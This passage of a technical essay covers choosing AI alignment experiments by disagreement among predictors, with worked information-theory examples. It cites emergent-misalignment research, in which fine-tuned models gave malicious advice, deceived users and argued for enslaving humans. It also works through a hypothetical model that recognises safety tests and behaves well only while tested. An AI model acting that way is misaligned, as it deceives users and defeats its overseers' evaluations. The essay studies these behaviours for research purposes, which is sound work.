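# Using disagreement among predictors to choose which alignment experiments to run

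## The proposal and the argument for it

To choose experiments by disagreement, researchers first obtain probabilities for the possible results of each proposed experiment from several predictors, which may be AI models, formal theories or people. They then run the experiments on which the predictions differ most. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1960s to distinguish between rival models of a physical process, and machine-learning researchers adopted it in the 1990s. AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, is a natural place to try it because alignment researchers can propose far more experiments than they can run.

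### Alignment experiments and what limits them

An alignment experiment tests whether an AI system has the intended goals and behaviour, or whether a training method produces them. In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to write code with security holes without telling the user. They report in *Emergent Misalignment* that, when given prompts unrelated to programming, the model gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued for enslaving humans. This did not happen when they added a harmless reason for the insecure code to the same data, such as a lesson on computer security.

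A second example concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to continue enormous amounts of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests whether the material about AI in that text changes how often the finished model picks a misaligned answer. Each test item offers two choices. In one item, the model has instructions to keep its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) secret. Being honest that such instructions exist counts as aligned, and obeying them counts as misaligned. The paper lists this item as borderline.

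Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less compute than pretraining one, and comparing versions of pretraining data requires pretraining a separate model on each. But there can still be many fine-tuning experiments to run. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) runs eight models on thirteen datasets that induce the effect Betley's group found. That makes 104 combinations before anyone varies the training set-up or the AI judge that grades the answers, both of which affect the measured rate of misalignment.

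People are scarce too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a grant programme to pay for the people, time and computing that alignment research needs. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. These were whole projects, some in mathematics or economics, so the ratio is only a loose guide to how many individual experiments go undone. Research agents, which are AI systems that write and run experiments themselves, ease the shortage of people, but *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) points out that running the candidate experiments still takes time and computing. Calendar time is the hardest of these limits to overcome with money, because an experiment whose design depends on the previous result has to wait for it.

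### Forecasts, Bayes' rule and bits

The proposal uses a little probability, which an example can illustrate. There are at least two explanations of why GPT-4o became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) holds that this fine-tuning erodes the alignment produced by earlier training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) holds, as its title indicates, that the fine-tuning draws on a persona, a character the model could already play. One way to distinguish between these explanations is to fine-tune a base model, which has had pretraining but no alignment training. If erosion is the full explanation, the fine-tuning should not have the same effect on a base model, because there is no earlier alignment to erode.

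A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a predictor attaches to a result in advance. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the erosion theory gives 0.1 to the base model becoming broadly misaligned and the persona theory gives 0.9. The prior is how much belief each theory has before the experiment, say 0.5 each. The posterior is how much it has afterwards, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

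$$P(\text{theory}\mid\text{result})=\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{theory})\;P(\text{theory})}{P(\text{result})}$$

If the base model becomes misaligned, the likelihood times the prior is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the persona theory and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the erosion theory. These sum to 0.5, the overall probability of the result, so the posterior of the persona theory is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty remains, in bits:

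$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Two theories at 0.5 each have an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. At 0.9 and 0.1 the entropy is 0.47 bits, so the experiment has removed 0.53. In this example the opposite result would have removed just as much in favour of the erosion theory. Had both theories given 0.9, either result would have left them at 0.5 each, and the experiment would have been worth nothing for choosing between them. (Base models do in fact become misaligned in this way, which counts against erosion as the whole explanation.)

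### The proposal

Researchers list the experiments they could run, called the candidate pool. Before they run any, each member of a committee of predictors gives probabilities for the results of every experiment. The researchers score each experiment with a selection rule, a formula that measures how much the committee's forecasts differ, and run the highest-scoring ones that the budget allows. They then give more weight to the predictors that forecast the results well, and repeat the scoring with the new weights. Scoring an experiment only requires asking the predictors for forecasts, however expensive the experiment would be to run.

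Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, gives a small working version for machine-learning research, where the aim is to explain why a change improved a model's score. His main simulation has five candidate explanations and ten possible follow-up experiments, of which the program can run four. After each experiment, the program uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the five explanations, then picks the next experiment.

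### Where the idea comes from

The practice of scoring experiments by the information they provide goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), he applied Claude Shannon's measure of information, devised for communication, to what an experimenter knows, starting from a prior. He intended it for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

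Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, reached a similar conclusion without using probabilities. Platt, a biophysicist, wanted to know why molecular biology and high-energy physics were moving so much faster than other fields. He thought it was because their practitioners wrote down several hypotheses and then looked for a crucial experiment, one whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one hypothesis. In one of his examples, benzene should have five disubstituted derivatives if the bonds in its ring alternate and three if they are all equivalent, and chemists found three. In the terms above, the two hypotheses gave forecasts of 0 and 1, so with even priors the count provided one bit of information. Platt also quotes the physicist Leo Szilard, who told a conference in 1958 that a biologist doing one stupid experiment a year could take fifty years to work out how proteins are made.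 Szilard thought there were only about five ways it could work, and that a few experiments would distinguish them.

Statisticians then turned the advice into formulas. *GPdoemd* (2018), which describes a software package for designing such experiments, credits Hunter and Reiner (1965) with what may be the earliest formula, which picks the next measurement where the models' predictions are furthest apart. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, objected that a wide gap means little where the predictions or the measurements are very uncertain. They instead maximised an upper bound on the expected change in entropy over the rival models. Later writers found it odd to maximise an upper bound.

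The word "committee" comes from machine learning. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) trains several learners on the same data, then requests the answer to a question on which they split evenly between yes and no. Its simplest example is a game in which the player tries to find a number between 0 and 1 by naming points and hearing whether each is too high or too low. Once the player has narrowed the number down to a hundredth of the range, 99 out of 100 randomly chosen points fall outside that interval and add no information. Asking about the interval's midpoint still halves the possibilities, so it gains one bit no matter how many questions came before. If the members of a large committee are spread over the interval, a point that splits them evenly will be close to the midpoint, so nobody needs to calculate where the midpoint is.

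Recent work applies the idea to scientific theories. In *ATLAS* (2026), Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues keep a set of small neural networks, each a hypothesis about how some agent learns from rewards, and search for the experiment that makes their predictions diverge. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a similar approach, a "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

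### Five premises

The argument for using disagreement among predictors to choose alignment experiments is that it lets researchers spend a small budget on the experiments they will learn the most from. This is true only if five assumptions hold.

1. The predictors' probabilities carry real knowledge. If they are guesses, the differences between them are noise and the rule does no better than a lottery.
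2. Where the predictors differ, the result will tell them apart. If the result is too noisy or too open to interpretation, each predictor can keep the view it had.
3. What the result tells apart matters for a decision about alignment. If it does not, researchers learn something and then do exactly what they would have done anyway.
4. At least one predictor is near the truth. If none is, the experiments promote the least wrong member of the committee, and a mistake that all of them share never shows up as disagreement.
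5. The candidate pool contains the experiments that matter. If it does not, the rule picks the best of a poor list.

There is some evidence that language models can predict the results of AI experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that predicted which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. It was right 77% of the time on the main test set and 63.6% of the time in a further test, where guessing would give 50%. Not every model can do this without further training. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model with eight billion parameters scored 20.13% on a similar task, well below guessing, and reached 77.1% only after training on thousands of labelled pairs. Both results concern benchmark scores, which are common in the published literature.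 New kinds of misbehaviour are probably harder to predict. Betley and colleagues surveyed experts before publishing their work on emergent misalignment, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the answers showed the effect was highly unexpected.

Their experiment also shows how a result can fail to settle a dispute. The *Persona Subspace* paper cites a replication attempt in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) became misaligned consistently across repeated training runs, mostly the largest ones. Someone who had forecast misalignment with probability 0.9 and then saw none in a single small model could reasonably attribute the result to the choice of model and keep their theory. The borderline question about the secret system prompt has a different problem, because two predictors may give different probabilities only because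 they disagree about which answer counts as misaligned.

An experiment that yields more bits does not necessarily lead to a better decision, and Lindley did not claim that it does. Whether erosion or a persona explains emergent misalignment could matter a good deal to a developer who has to choose between repairing models after fine-tuning and changing what goes into pretraining, but much less to someone who will do both regardless. Even when the aim is just to identify the right theory, the experiment with the largest expected gain in bits may not be the best one. *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) notes that one can construct cases in which Box and Hill's rule ranks one experiment higher although another gives a better chance of reaching the right conclusion.

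Older papers explicitly assume that the candidate models include the true one. Sidik, in *Kullback-Leibler Information Function and the Sequential Selection of Experiments*, a NASA report, assumes that exactly one of the listed models is true. Seung and colleagues assume that their learners can represent the target rule perfectly. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) explains why the assumption matters: if one model is correct, the next observation should fall close to its prediction and so provide evidence against the others. This reasoning fails if none of the models is correct. Éltető and colleagues warn that a badly wrong set of models can lead researchers to collect irrelevant data, and they cite cases in which randomly chosen experiments did better. Alignment researchers have particular reason to worry about this. A committee of the experts whom Betley's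 group surveyed might well have agreed that training on insecure code would do little harm outside programming, and a rule that selects experiments by disagreement would then have skipped that experiment.

Selecting by disagreement among predictors could not have chosen the experiment unless someone had already listed it. Platt wrote that devising hypotheses and crucial experiments takes "intellectual inventions", and his steps do not include a method for producing them. Guo's program doesn't generate explanations or experiments either, so someone has to list both first.

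## How disagreement is measured, and how it differs from uncertainty

Researchers need to measure how much the committee disagrees about each experiment on their list. The earliest committee methods counted votes, which works when results involve no chance. But the results of alignment experiments often depend partly on chance, and predictors can then be very unsure about a result without disagreeing about it.

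### Query by committee

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analyse a version of query by committee that has only two members. A learner has to sort examples into two classes. Unlabelled examples are free, but the learner has to pay a teacher for each label. A hypothesis is a rule that gives every possible example a label, and the version space is the set of hypotheses that fit all the labels so far. The algorithm runs as follows:

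1. Draw an unlabelled example at random.
2. Pick two hypotheses at random from the version space, in proportion to their prior probabilities, and have each label the example.
3. If the two labels agree, discard the example and go back to step 1.
4. If they differ, buy the true label and remove from the version space every hypothesis that got it wrong. Then go back to step 1.
5. Stop after a long enough run of discarded examples. Label new examples with a hypothesis picked at random from the remaining version space.

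The run of discarded examples in step 5 has to be longer if the learner has requested more labels. For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, a learner that has requested ten labels stops after discarding 180 examples in a row.

The algorithm tends to find informative examples without calculating information, because two random hypotheses are most likely to differ on an example that divides the version space evenly. If a fraction $F$ of the version space gives an example one label and the rest gives it the other, the two hypotheses differ with probability $2F(1-F)$. Learning the true label provides $H(F)$ bits of information on average, where $H(F)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability $F$. Both quantities are highest at $F=1/2$ and fall to zero when the whole version space agrees.

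### What the 1997 theorem proves

Freund and colleagues proved that this procedure can save an exponential number of labels. Suppose that the next label the algorithm buys always has an expected value of at least $g$ bits, however much the learner already knows. Suppose also that the hypotheses have a finite VC dimension $d$, a standard measure of how varied a set of rules is. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm reaches an error below $\varepsilon$ after buying fewer than

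$$n_0=\frac{10(d+1)}{g}\,\ln\frac{4m_0}{\delta}$$

labels, where $m_0$ is a limit on how many unlabelled examples it has to look through. This limit grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, so the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. With $d=10$, $g=0.672$, an error of 1% and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 3,700 labels. That is not an impressive guarantee in itself, but halving the error to 0.5% adds only about 126 more.

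In the number-guessing game described earlier, a player who always asks about the midpoint needs nine questions to get the error below one in a thousand, while a player who asks about random points needs about 665 to get the average error that low.

The proof depends on how quickly random examples become uninformative. As the learner improves, it can already predict most labels, so the labels of $m$ random examples together provide only about $(d+1)\log_2(m/d)$ bits. The labels that the algorithm requests are a subset of these, so they cannot provide more in total. If each requested label still provides at least $g$ bits on average, requests must become rarer. Eventually the algorithm discards enough examples in a row to stop, and by then two random hypotheses almost always agree.

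Agreement among the committee members implies accuracy only because the theorem treats the true rule as a random draw from the same distribution as the members. The probability that a member is wrong about an example then equals the probability that two members differ on it. Nothing similar holds for a committee of three AI models, which can agree on nearly every experiment and still be wrong.

The theorem also assumes that the labels contain no noise and that the hypotheses include the true rule. The prior does not have to be exactly right. If it understates the probability of some hypotheses by up to a factor $\lambda$, the algorithm must search about $\lambda^2$ times as many unlabelled examples, but the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of $\lambda$. If the hypotheses leave out the truth, however, the prior gives it a probability of zero, and no finite $\lambda$ is large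 enough to correct for that. Freund and colleagues list noisy labels and truths outside the hypothesis class as open problems. They establish the minimum of $g$ bits per label for perceptrons (simple linear classifiers) when the examples and the prior are both close to uniform.

Their paper also shows that a learner can gain information from every question without improving on many of the examples it will face. Suppose the learner must find two thresholds, and half of future examples depend on each. It could ask only about the first threshold, gain a full bit from every question, and never get better at predicting examples that depend on the second. Query by committee avoids this because it filters a random stream of examples, so examples about the second threshold keep arriving and the members keep disagreeing about them. Researchers who take the highest-scoring experiment from a fixed list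 lack this protection.

### Three measures of disagreement

Two hypotheses that each give a definite label either agree or disagree, but predictors that give probabilities can differ by a little or a lot. Suppose there are $K$ predictors, predictor $i$ gives probability $p_i(y)$ to result $y$, and $\bar p(y)$ is the average of these probabilities across predictors.

Vote entropy is the closest to the original method. Each predictor votes for the result it considers most likely, and the score is the entropy of the vote shares:

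$$-\sum_y \frac{V(y)}{K}\log_2\frac{V(y)}{K}$$

where $V(y)$ is the number of votes for result $y$. The trouble is that a vote contains no information about confidence. Two predictors that give a result 0.51 and 0.49 get a vote entropy of 1 bit, and so do two that give it 0.99 and 0.01.

The variance of the predictions does take the size of the difference into account. For a yes-or-no result it is

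$$\frac1K\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

where $p_i$ is predictor $i$'s probability of yes. Chemists use its square root, the standard deviation, to decide which arrangements of atoms need an expensive quantum-mechanical calculation. According to Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, a typical committee in that field has three to eight models. They also report that in several recent comparisons the committee's disagreement was only weakly related to its true error. That is unsurprising, since the formula measures how far the models are from each other and does not contain the truth.

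Variance also undervalues disagreement about rare events. Forecasts of 0.45 and 0.55 have the same variance (0.0025) as forecasts of 0.01 and 0.11, but rates of 1% and 11% are far easier to tell apart than rates of 45% and 55%. By the formula below, which measures disagreement in bits, the rare-event forecasts disagree about five times as much (0.037 against 0.007). This matters for alignment because many behaviours researchers worry about are rare. Bootstrap-LV, an older method, partly corrects for this undervaluing by dividing the variance by the average probability of the less likely result.

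The third measure is the average divergence from the committee mean:

$$\frac1K\sum_i\sum_y p_i(y)\log_2\frac{p_i(y)}{\bar p(y)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the average forecast would describe the world if predictor $i$ were right. The whole expression is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero only if all the forecasts are identical, and it works for any number of possible results. *Active Learning for Probability Estimation using Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Melville, Yang and colleagues, 2005) uses it to choose training examples for classifiers that must produce good probabilities, such as the probability that a customer will respond to an offer. *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification* (McCallum and Nigam, 1998) had already used a similar measure to choose documents.

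### The entropy identity

The reason to prefer the average divergence is that it is the difference between two kinds of uncertainty. To see this, give each predictor a weight $w_i$, the probability that it is the right one, so that the weights sum to 1 and the average forecast is $\bar p(y)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y)$. Substituting this average into the formula for entropy gives

$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_y \bar p(y)\log_2\bar p(y)=-\sum_i w_i\sum_y p_i(y)\log_2\bar p(y)$$

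Now write $\log_2\bar p(y)$ as $\log_2 p_i(y)-\log_2\frac{p_i(y)}{\bar p(y)}$ and separate the two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\sum_i w_i\,H(p_i)+\sum_i w_i\sum_y p_i(y)\log_2\frac{p_i(y)}{\bar p(y)}$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged forecast, which measures how unsure the committee as a whole is about the result. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual forecasts. The last term is the disagreement, the average divergence of those forecasts from the committee mean, with weights in place of $1/K$.

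The disagreement is also the expected information gain about which predictor is right. By Bayes' rule, a result $y$ multiplies predictor $i$'s weight $w_i$ by $p_i(y)/\bar p(y)$, the fraction inside the logarithm. Averaging the logarithm over predictors and results gives the entropy of the weights before the experiment minus their expected entropy afterwards. In the earlier example of the erosion and persona theories, the identity gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, the same as calculating the gain directly with Bayes' rule.

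*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) turned the identity into a selection rule called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). The learner is a classifier with uncertain parameters, and each possible setting of the parameters serves as a committee member. BALD looks for the example where the classifier's overall forecast is most uncertain while the forecasts from individual settings are confident. Its score equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the parameters, but is much easier to calculate. BALD needs only the current forecasts, whereas calculating the reduction directly means updating beliefs about the parameters for every possible answer to every candidate question, or 2,000 updates for 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

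The disagreement score depends on how much weight researchers give each predictor, as well as on the forecasts. If a committee gives 0.9 and one dissenter gives 0.1, but the dissenter has only 1% of the weight, the disagreement is about 0.02 bits. The score also has a ceiling, because an experiment cannot provide more information about the predictors than there is uncertainty about its result. With three equally weighted predictors and a yes-or-no result, the maximum is 0.92 bits, which occurs when two are certain of one answer and the third is certain of the other.

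At least one published formula for disagreement can exceed this ceiling. In ATLAS, Éltető and colleagues simulate an experiment with each of their models, then calculate how much more probable the simulated data are under the model that produced them than under the other models. This works even when the result is a long sequence of choices and there are too many possible sequences to list. For forecasts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives 1.69 bits, but the uncertainty about which of three equally trusted predictors is right is only 1.58 bits. The score can still be used to rank experiments, but it doesn't measure how many bits researchers will gain.

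### Four experiments

An example with three equally trusted predictors and four invented experiments, each with a yes-or-no result, shows how disagreement differs from uncertainty. The forecasts are the probabilities of yes, and the last three columns are in bits.

| Experiment | Forecasts | Entropy of the averaged forecast | Average entropy of the forecasts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
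| Coin toss | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Split | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Consensus | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Near tie | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The averaged forecast for the split experiment is 1.9 / 3 = 0.633, which has an entropy of 0.95 bits. The individual forecasts all have the same entropy, 0.47 bits, because 0.9 and 0.1 are equally far from certainty. The difference is 0.48 bits.

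Bayes' rule gives the same number. Before the experiment, there are $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits of uncertainty about which of the three predictors is right. A yes changes their weights to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05 and leaves 1.24 bits. A no changes them to 0.09, 0.09 and 0.82 and leaves 0.87 bits. Weighted by how likely each result is, the remaining uncertainty averages 1.11 bits, which is 0.48 less than before. Most of the expected gain comes from a no, the less likely result, because a yes leaves most of the weight on the two predictors that said 0.9, which this experiment can't tell apart.

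In the coin-toss experiment, the committee is about as unsure of the result as it can be, but neither result would change any predictor's weight, so the experiment scores zero. The consensus experiment also scores zero, although all three predictors are nearly certain of its result. Its score would be the same whether their forecast of 0.95 was excellent or terrible.

### Outcome noise

The average entropy of the individual forecasts is the outcome noise, meaning the uncertainty about the result that would remain even if researchers knew which predictor was right. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (1999), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers*, illustrate it with a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A classifier that has learned this will always predict heads and be wrong on 45% of tosses, but more tosses won't improve it. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan therefore preferred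 to compare several models that were plausible given the data. If the data do not yet determine the coin's bias, these models will give different estimates of it, and the estimates will converge as tosses accumulate.

Chance enters alignment experiments in the same way. Suppose a small model becomes misaligned in half of all fine-tuning runs, depending on the random seed that sets the order of the training data. If all three predictors estimate this rate correctly, each will give a 0.5 probability of misalignment for a single run, and the run will show only whether that particular seed led to misalignment.

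A rule that picks the experiment with the most uncertain result would rank the coin toss and the near tie first, at 1 bit each, and the split experiment third, even though the split experiment is expected to provide about 25 times as much information as the near tie. Running the coin toss leaves every predictor's weight unchanged, and each still gives 0.5 for the next seed, so the experiment ranks first again. Researchers following this rule could use their entire budget on new seeds. By contrast, the split experiment's disagreement score falls once they have run it. A repeat would be expected to provide about a third of a bit after a no and 0.12 bits after a yes.

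Houlsby and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points at the boundary between two classes. Maximum entropy sampling, which picks the point with the most uncertain label, and query by committee with votes both did poorly. On many of their real datasets, maximum entropy sampling did about as well as BALD, which they take as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. This follows from the identity, because without noise the average individual entropy is zero and uncertainty equals disagreement. That is also why the original committee algorithm didn't need to distinguish the two. If every experiment has the same amount of noise, subtracting it does not change the ranking. Neither condition is likely to hold for alignment experiments, where one result may be an average over thousands of answers and another may come from a single training run.

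Researchers can often reduce outcome noise by repeating an experiment. One run of the near-tie experiment is worth 0.02 bits. But if the three predictors believe that misalignment occurs in 60%, 50% and 40% of runs, a hundred independent runs would be worth about 0.9 bits, because the three rates would be fairly easy to tell apart. A hundred runs of the coin-toss experiment would still be worth nothing. It makes sense to ask predictors to forecast the result that researchers will report, such as the rate over a hundred runs, and to score the experiment on those forecasts, because single-run forecasts would undervalue any experiment that is easy to repeat.

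### Cases in which the score misleads

The formula treats all the uncertainty in an individual forecast as outcome noise, including uncertainty that comes from the predictor's own ignorance. For example, three predictors might each give equal credence to the erosion theory and the persona theory. If the theories give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 that a base model will become misaligned, each predictor averages them and answers 0.5. Their disagreement is zero, as it was for the coin toss, even though the experiment would provide an expected 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right. A forecast of 0.5 alone doesn't show whether the predictor knows the result is random or has no idea what it will be. Researchers can get around this by asking each predictor for its forecast under each theory, and then treating the theories as the members of the committee.

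Some predictors differ only in how confident their probabilities are. For example, two predictors may share the same view of how AI systems work, but one gives an outcome a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.95. Their disagreement is 0.085 bits, over four times that of the near tie. This expected information gain is real, because an outcome that happens 70% of the time is different from one that happens 95% of the time. But researchers would learn which predictor's level of confidence is right, and they could find that out more easily by comparing old forecasts with known results.

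Houlsby and colleagues give a version of their formula that can handle this. It divides the unknowns into those of interest and those that are a nuisance, and averages the forecasts over the nuisance before it measures disagreement. Here the theory is of interest and the boldness is the nuisance. Suppose that two theories each have a bold and a cautious advocate, all equally trusted:

| Experiment | Theory 1 (bold, cautious) | Theory 2 (bold, cautious) | Disagreement among all four, in bits | Disagreement between the theories, in bits |
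|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theories agree | 0.95, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Theories conflict | 0.95, 0.70 | 0.05, 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

When the theories agree, both average 0.825 and the score is zero. When they conflict, the averages are 0.825 and 0.175, and most of the disagreement remains. The 0.09 bits removed in both rows are the disagreement about boldness. Vote entropy also removes this disagreement, since it counts both 0.7 and 0.95 as votes for yes, but it discards confidence in every other case too.

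An ambiguous description of an experiment causes a more serious problem. Suppose two predictors are asked whether a model "becomes misaligned" after fine-tuning. One takes this to mean that at least one of a hundred answers is misaligned, and gives a probability of 0.9. The other takes it to mean that at least twenty are, and gives 0.1. They may expect the same behaviour, but the formula still gives the experiment a score of 0.53 bits. If researchers then run the experiment and count a single misaligned answer as enough, the result will most likely favour the first predictor, only because it guessed what the question meant. That predictor will then have more weight in every later choice of experiment.

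Ambiguity can also hide a real disagreement. One predictor might expect frequent misbehaviour but read the question strictly, while another expects misbehaviour to be rare but reads the question loosely. Both could then give 0.8, so the disagreement score would be zero. If both had read the question strictly, the second might have given 0.1, and the score would have been 0.40 bits.

It is better to remove ambiguity from an experiment's description before asking for forecasts than to average over the possible interpretations, because averaging lowers the score of experiments that would be informative if described properly. Removing the ambiguity means specifying the model, the number of runs, how answers are graded and the threshold that counts as a yes. If the forecasts still differ after that, the difference is more likely to concern the AI system.

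Answers to even a precise question can differ for reasons unrelated to rival theories. Éltető and colleagues point out that neural networks in an ordinary ensemble may disagree merely because they started from different random settings. A language model that answers with some randomness may likewise give 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 when asked the same question three times, which would be enough to produce the whole score of the near tie. The risk is greater with a long list of experiments, because the highest scores will tend to include some that random variation has pushed up. Asking each predictor several times and averaging its answers before comparing it with the others removes much of this variation. Repeating a question to a single predictor also shows how large a score can arise by chance, so researchers can disregard experiments that score no higher.

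## What the information is about, and what it is worth

A disagreement score measures only information about which predictor is right, however carefully researchers calculate it. A safety team usually wants to know something about the AI system itself, such as why it behaves well in tests. The people who decide whether to release the system want to know whether releasing it would be a mistake. An experiment can therefore settle which predictor is right without helping either group, and the best experiment to run can be one on which all the predictors agree.

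### Predictors and hypotheses

Suppose a model has passed a safety test. It passed either because it has the intended disposition and will behave the same way in ordinary use, or because it recognises tests and behaves well only during them. Each explanation has a prior probability of 0.5. The researchers can run a further test, and two equally trusted predictors forecast whether the model will pass it.

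If one predictor gives the model a 0.9 chance of passing a test and the other gives it 0.3, their disagreement is 0.30 bits. But they may disagree only about how difficult the test is, and each may think the model's chance of passing is the same under both explanations. The result would then help show which predictor judged the difficulty better, but the probability of each explanation would stay at 0.5.

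Both predictors could also give 0.6, and so show no disagreement, while differing about what the result would mean. One gets 0.6 by averaging a 0.9 chance of passing if the model has the intended disposition and a 0.3 chance if it is recognising tests, so on its numbers the test provides 0.30 bits about the model. The other thinks the chance is 0.6 in either case, so on its numbers the test provides no information. Alignment researchers disagree in this way about experiments on present models, which some consider good evidence about far more capable systems and others consider nearly irrelevant. As before, the remedy is to ask each predictor for a forecast under each hypothesis.

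Disagreement among predictors is a safe guide to information about a hypothesis when the predictors agree on what each hypothesis implies and differ only in how likely they think it is. For example, two predictors may both accept the figures of 0.9 and 0.3, while one is 90% confident that the model has the intended disposition and the other is 10% confident. Their forecasts are then 0.84 and 0.36, and their disagreement is 0.18 bits, while the test provides 0.30 bits about the model. The disagreement can't exceed the information about the hypothesis, because the result can bear on which predictor is right only by bearing on the hypothesis. The disagreement score is therefore a lower bound on the information about the model, which may be high even when the score is low.

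### Expected information gain for a hypothesis

Lindley's measure of information applies to anything that has a probability. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, write it for an unspecified quantity $\psi$, which could be the right predictor, the true hypothesis about a model, or the answer to some later question. If $x$ is an experiment and $y$ its result, the expected information gain is

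$$\text{EIG}_\psi(x)=\mathbb{E}_y\big[H(p(\psi))-H(p(\psi\mid x,y))\big]$$

An experiment's score is the entropy of $\psi$ now, minus the average entropy of $\psi$ once the result is known. Researchers have to choose $\psi$ before they can calculate the score, and the same experiment has a different score for each choice.

Here $\psi$ is the explanation of why the model passed its first test, and the researchers are considering three further tests. The probabilities are invented, and the last two columns are in bits.

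| Test | Chance of passing with the intended disposition | Chance of passing by recognising tests | Uncertainty about the result | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the first test | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Test disguised as ordinary use | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Test with a few telltale signs removed | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The researchers expect the model to pass the disguised test with probability 0.6. If it passes, the probability that it has the intended disposition rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and if it fails, the probability drops to 0.125. The remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits after a pass and 0.54 bits after a failure, an average of 0.70, so they expect the test to remove 0.30 of the original 1 bit.

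The test with a few signs removed also has a 0.6 chance of a pass, so its result is exactly as uncertain as the disguised test's. But a pass would move the probability only to 0.58, and a failure only to 0.375. The expected gain is about a tenth of that from the disguised test.

Repeating the first test provides no information about which of the two explanations is correct. A hundred passes in a row would leave the probability of each at 0.5, though they would be good evidence for a different hypothesis, that the model passes this test reliably.

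These scores are accurate only if the probabilities in the middle columns are. A model that is very good at recognising tests might recognise the disguised one and pass with probability 0.9 too. The disguised test would then be worth nothing, but researchers who still believed the figure of 0.3 would raise their confidence in the model to 0.75 after a pass.

### The Box–Hill criterion

Box and Hill's formula predates the disagreement score and is closely related to it. It takes every ordered pair of hypotheses, measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, and weights each divergence by the probabilities of the two hypotheses:

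$$B=\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j\sum_y p_i(y)\log_2\frac{p_i(y)}{p_j(y)}$$

The expected information gain compares each hypothesis with the average forecast $\bar p$, whereas this formula compares each hypothesis with every other one. Because the logarithm is concave, $\log_2\bar p(y)$ is at least as large as $\sum_j w_j\log_2 p_j(y)$. The expected gain subtracts the first term, so replacing it with the second never lowers the score. Box and Hill therefore maximised an upper bound on the expected gain.

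The criterion gives 0.66 bits for the disguised test, whose true expected gain is 0.30 bits. It gives 0.06 bits for the test with a few signs removed, whose true expected gain is 0.03 bits. Both measures rank the disguised test higher, and selecting an experiment requires only the correct ranking.

The bound can also rank experiments in the wrong order. With two equally weighted hypotheses, an experiment with forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected gain of 0.53 bits, while one with forecasts of 0.5 and 0.0001 has an expected gain of 0.31 bits. Box and Hill's criterion scores them at 1.27 and 1.66, so it picks the less informative one. This happens because the divergence between two forecasts grows without limit as one of them approaches zero. If one committee member habitually gave extreme probabilities, that member's forecasts would determine most of the choices of experiment.

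### When the criterion reduces to a variance

Many alignment experiments produce a number, such as the percentage of answers that a judge marks as misaligned. Suppose that hypothesis $i$ predicts the value $m_i$, and that the measurement is normally distributed around this value with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every hypothesis. Box and Hill's criterion then becomes very simple, as Guo proves in two steps.

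The first is to find the divergence between two hypotheses. With natural logarithms, the log of the ratio of their probability densities at a result $y$ is

$$\ln\frac{p_i(y)}{p_j(y)}=\frac{(y-m_j)^2-(y-m_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If hypothesis $i$ is true, $(y-m_i)^2$ averages $\sigma^2$ and $(y-m_j)^2$ averages $\sigma^2+(m_i-m_j)^2$. The noise cancels, and the divergence is $(m_i-m_j)^2/2\sigma^2$.

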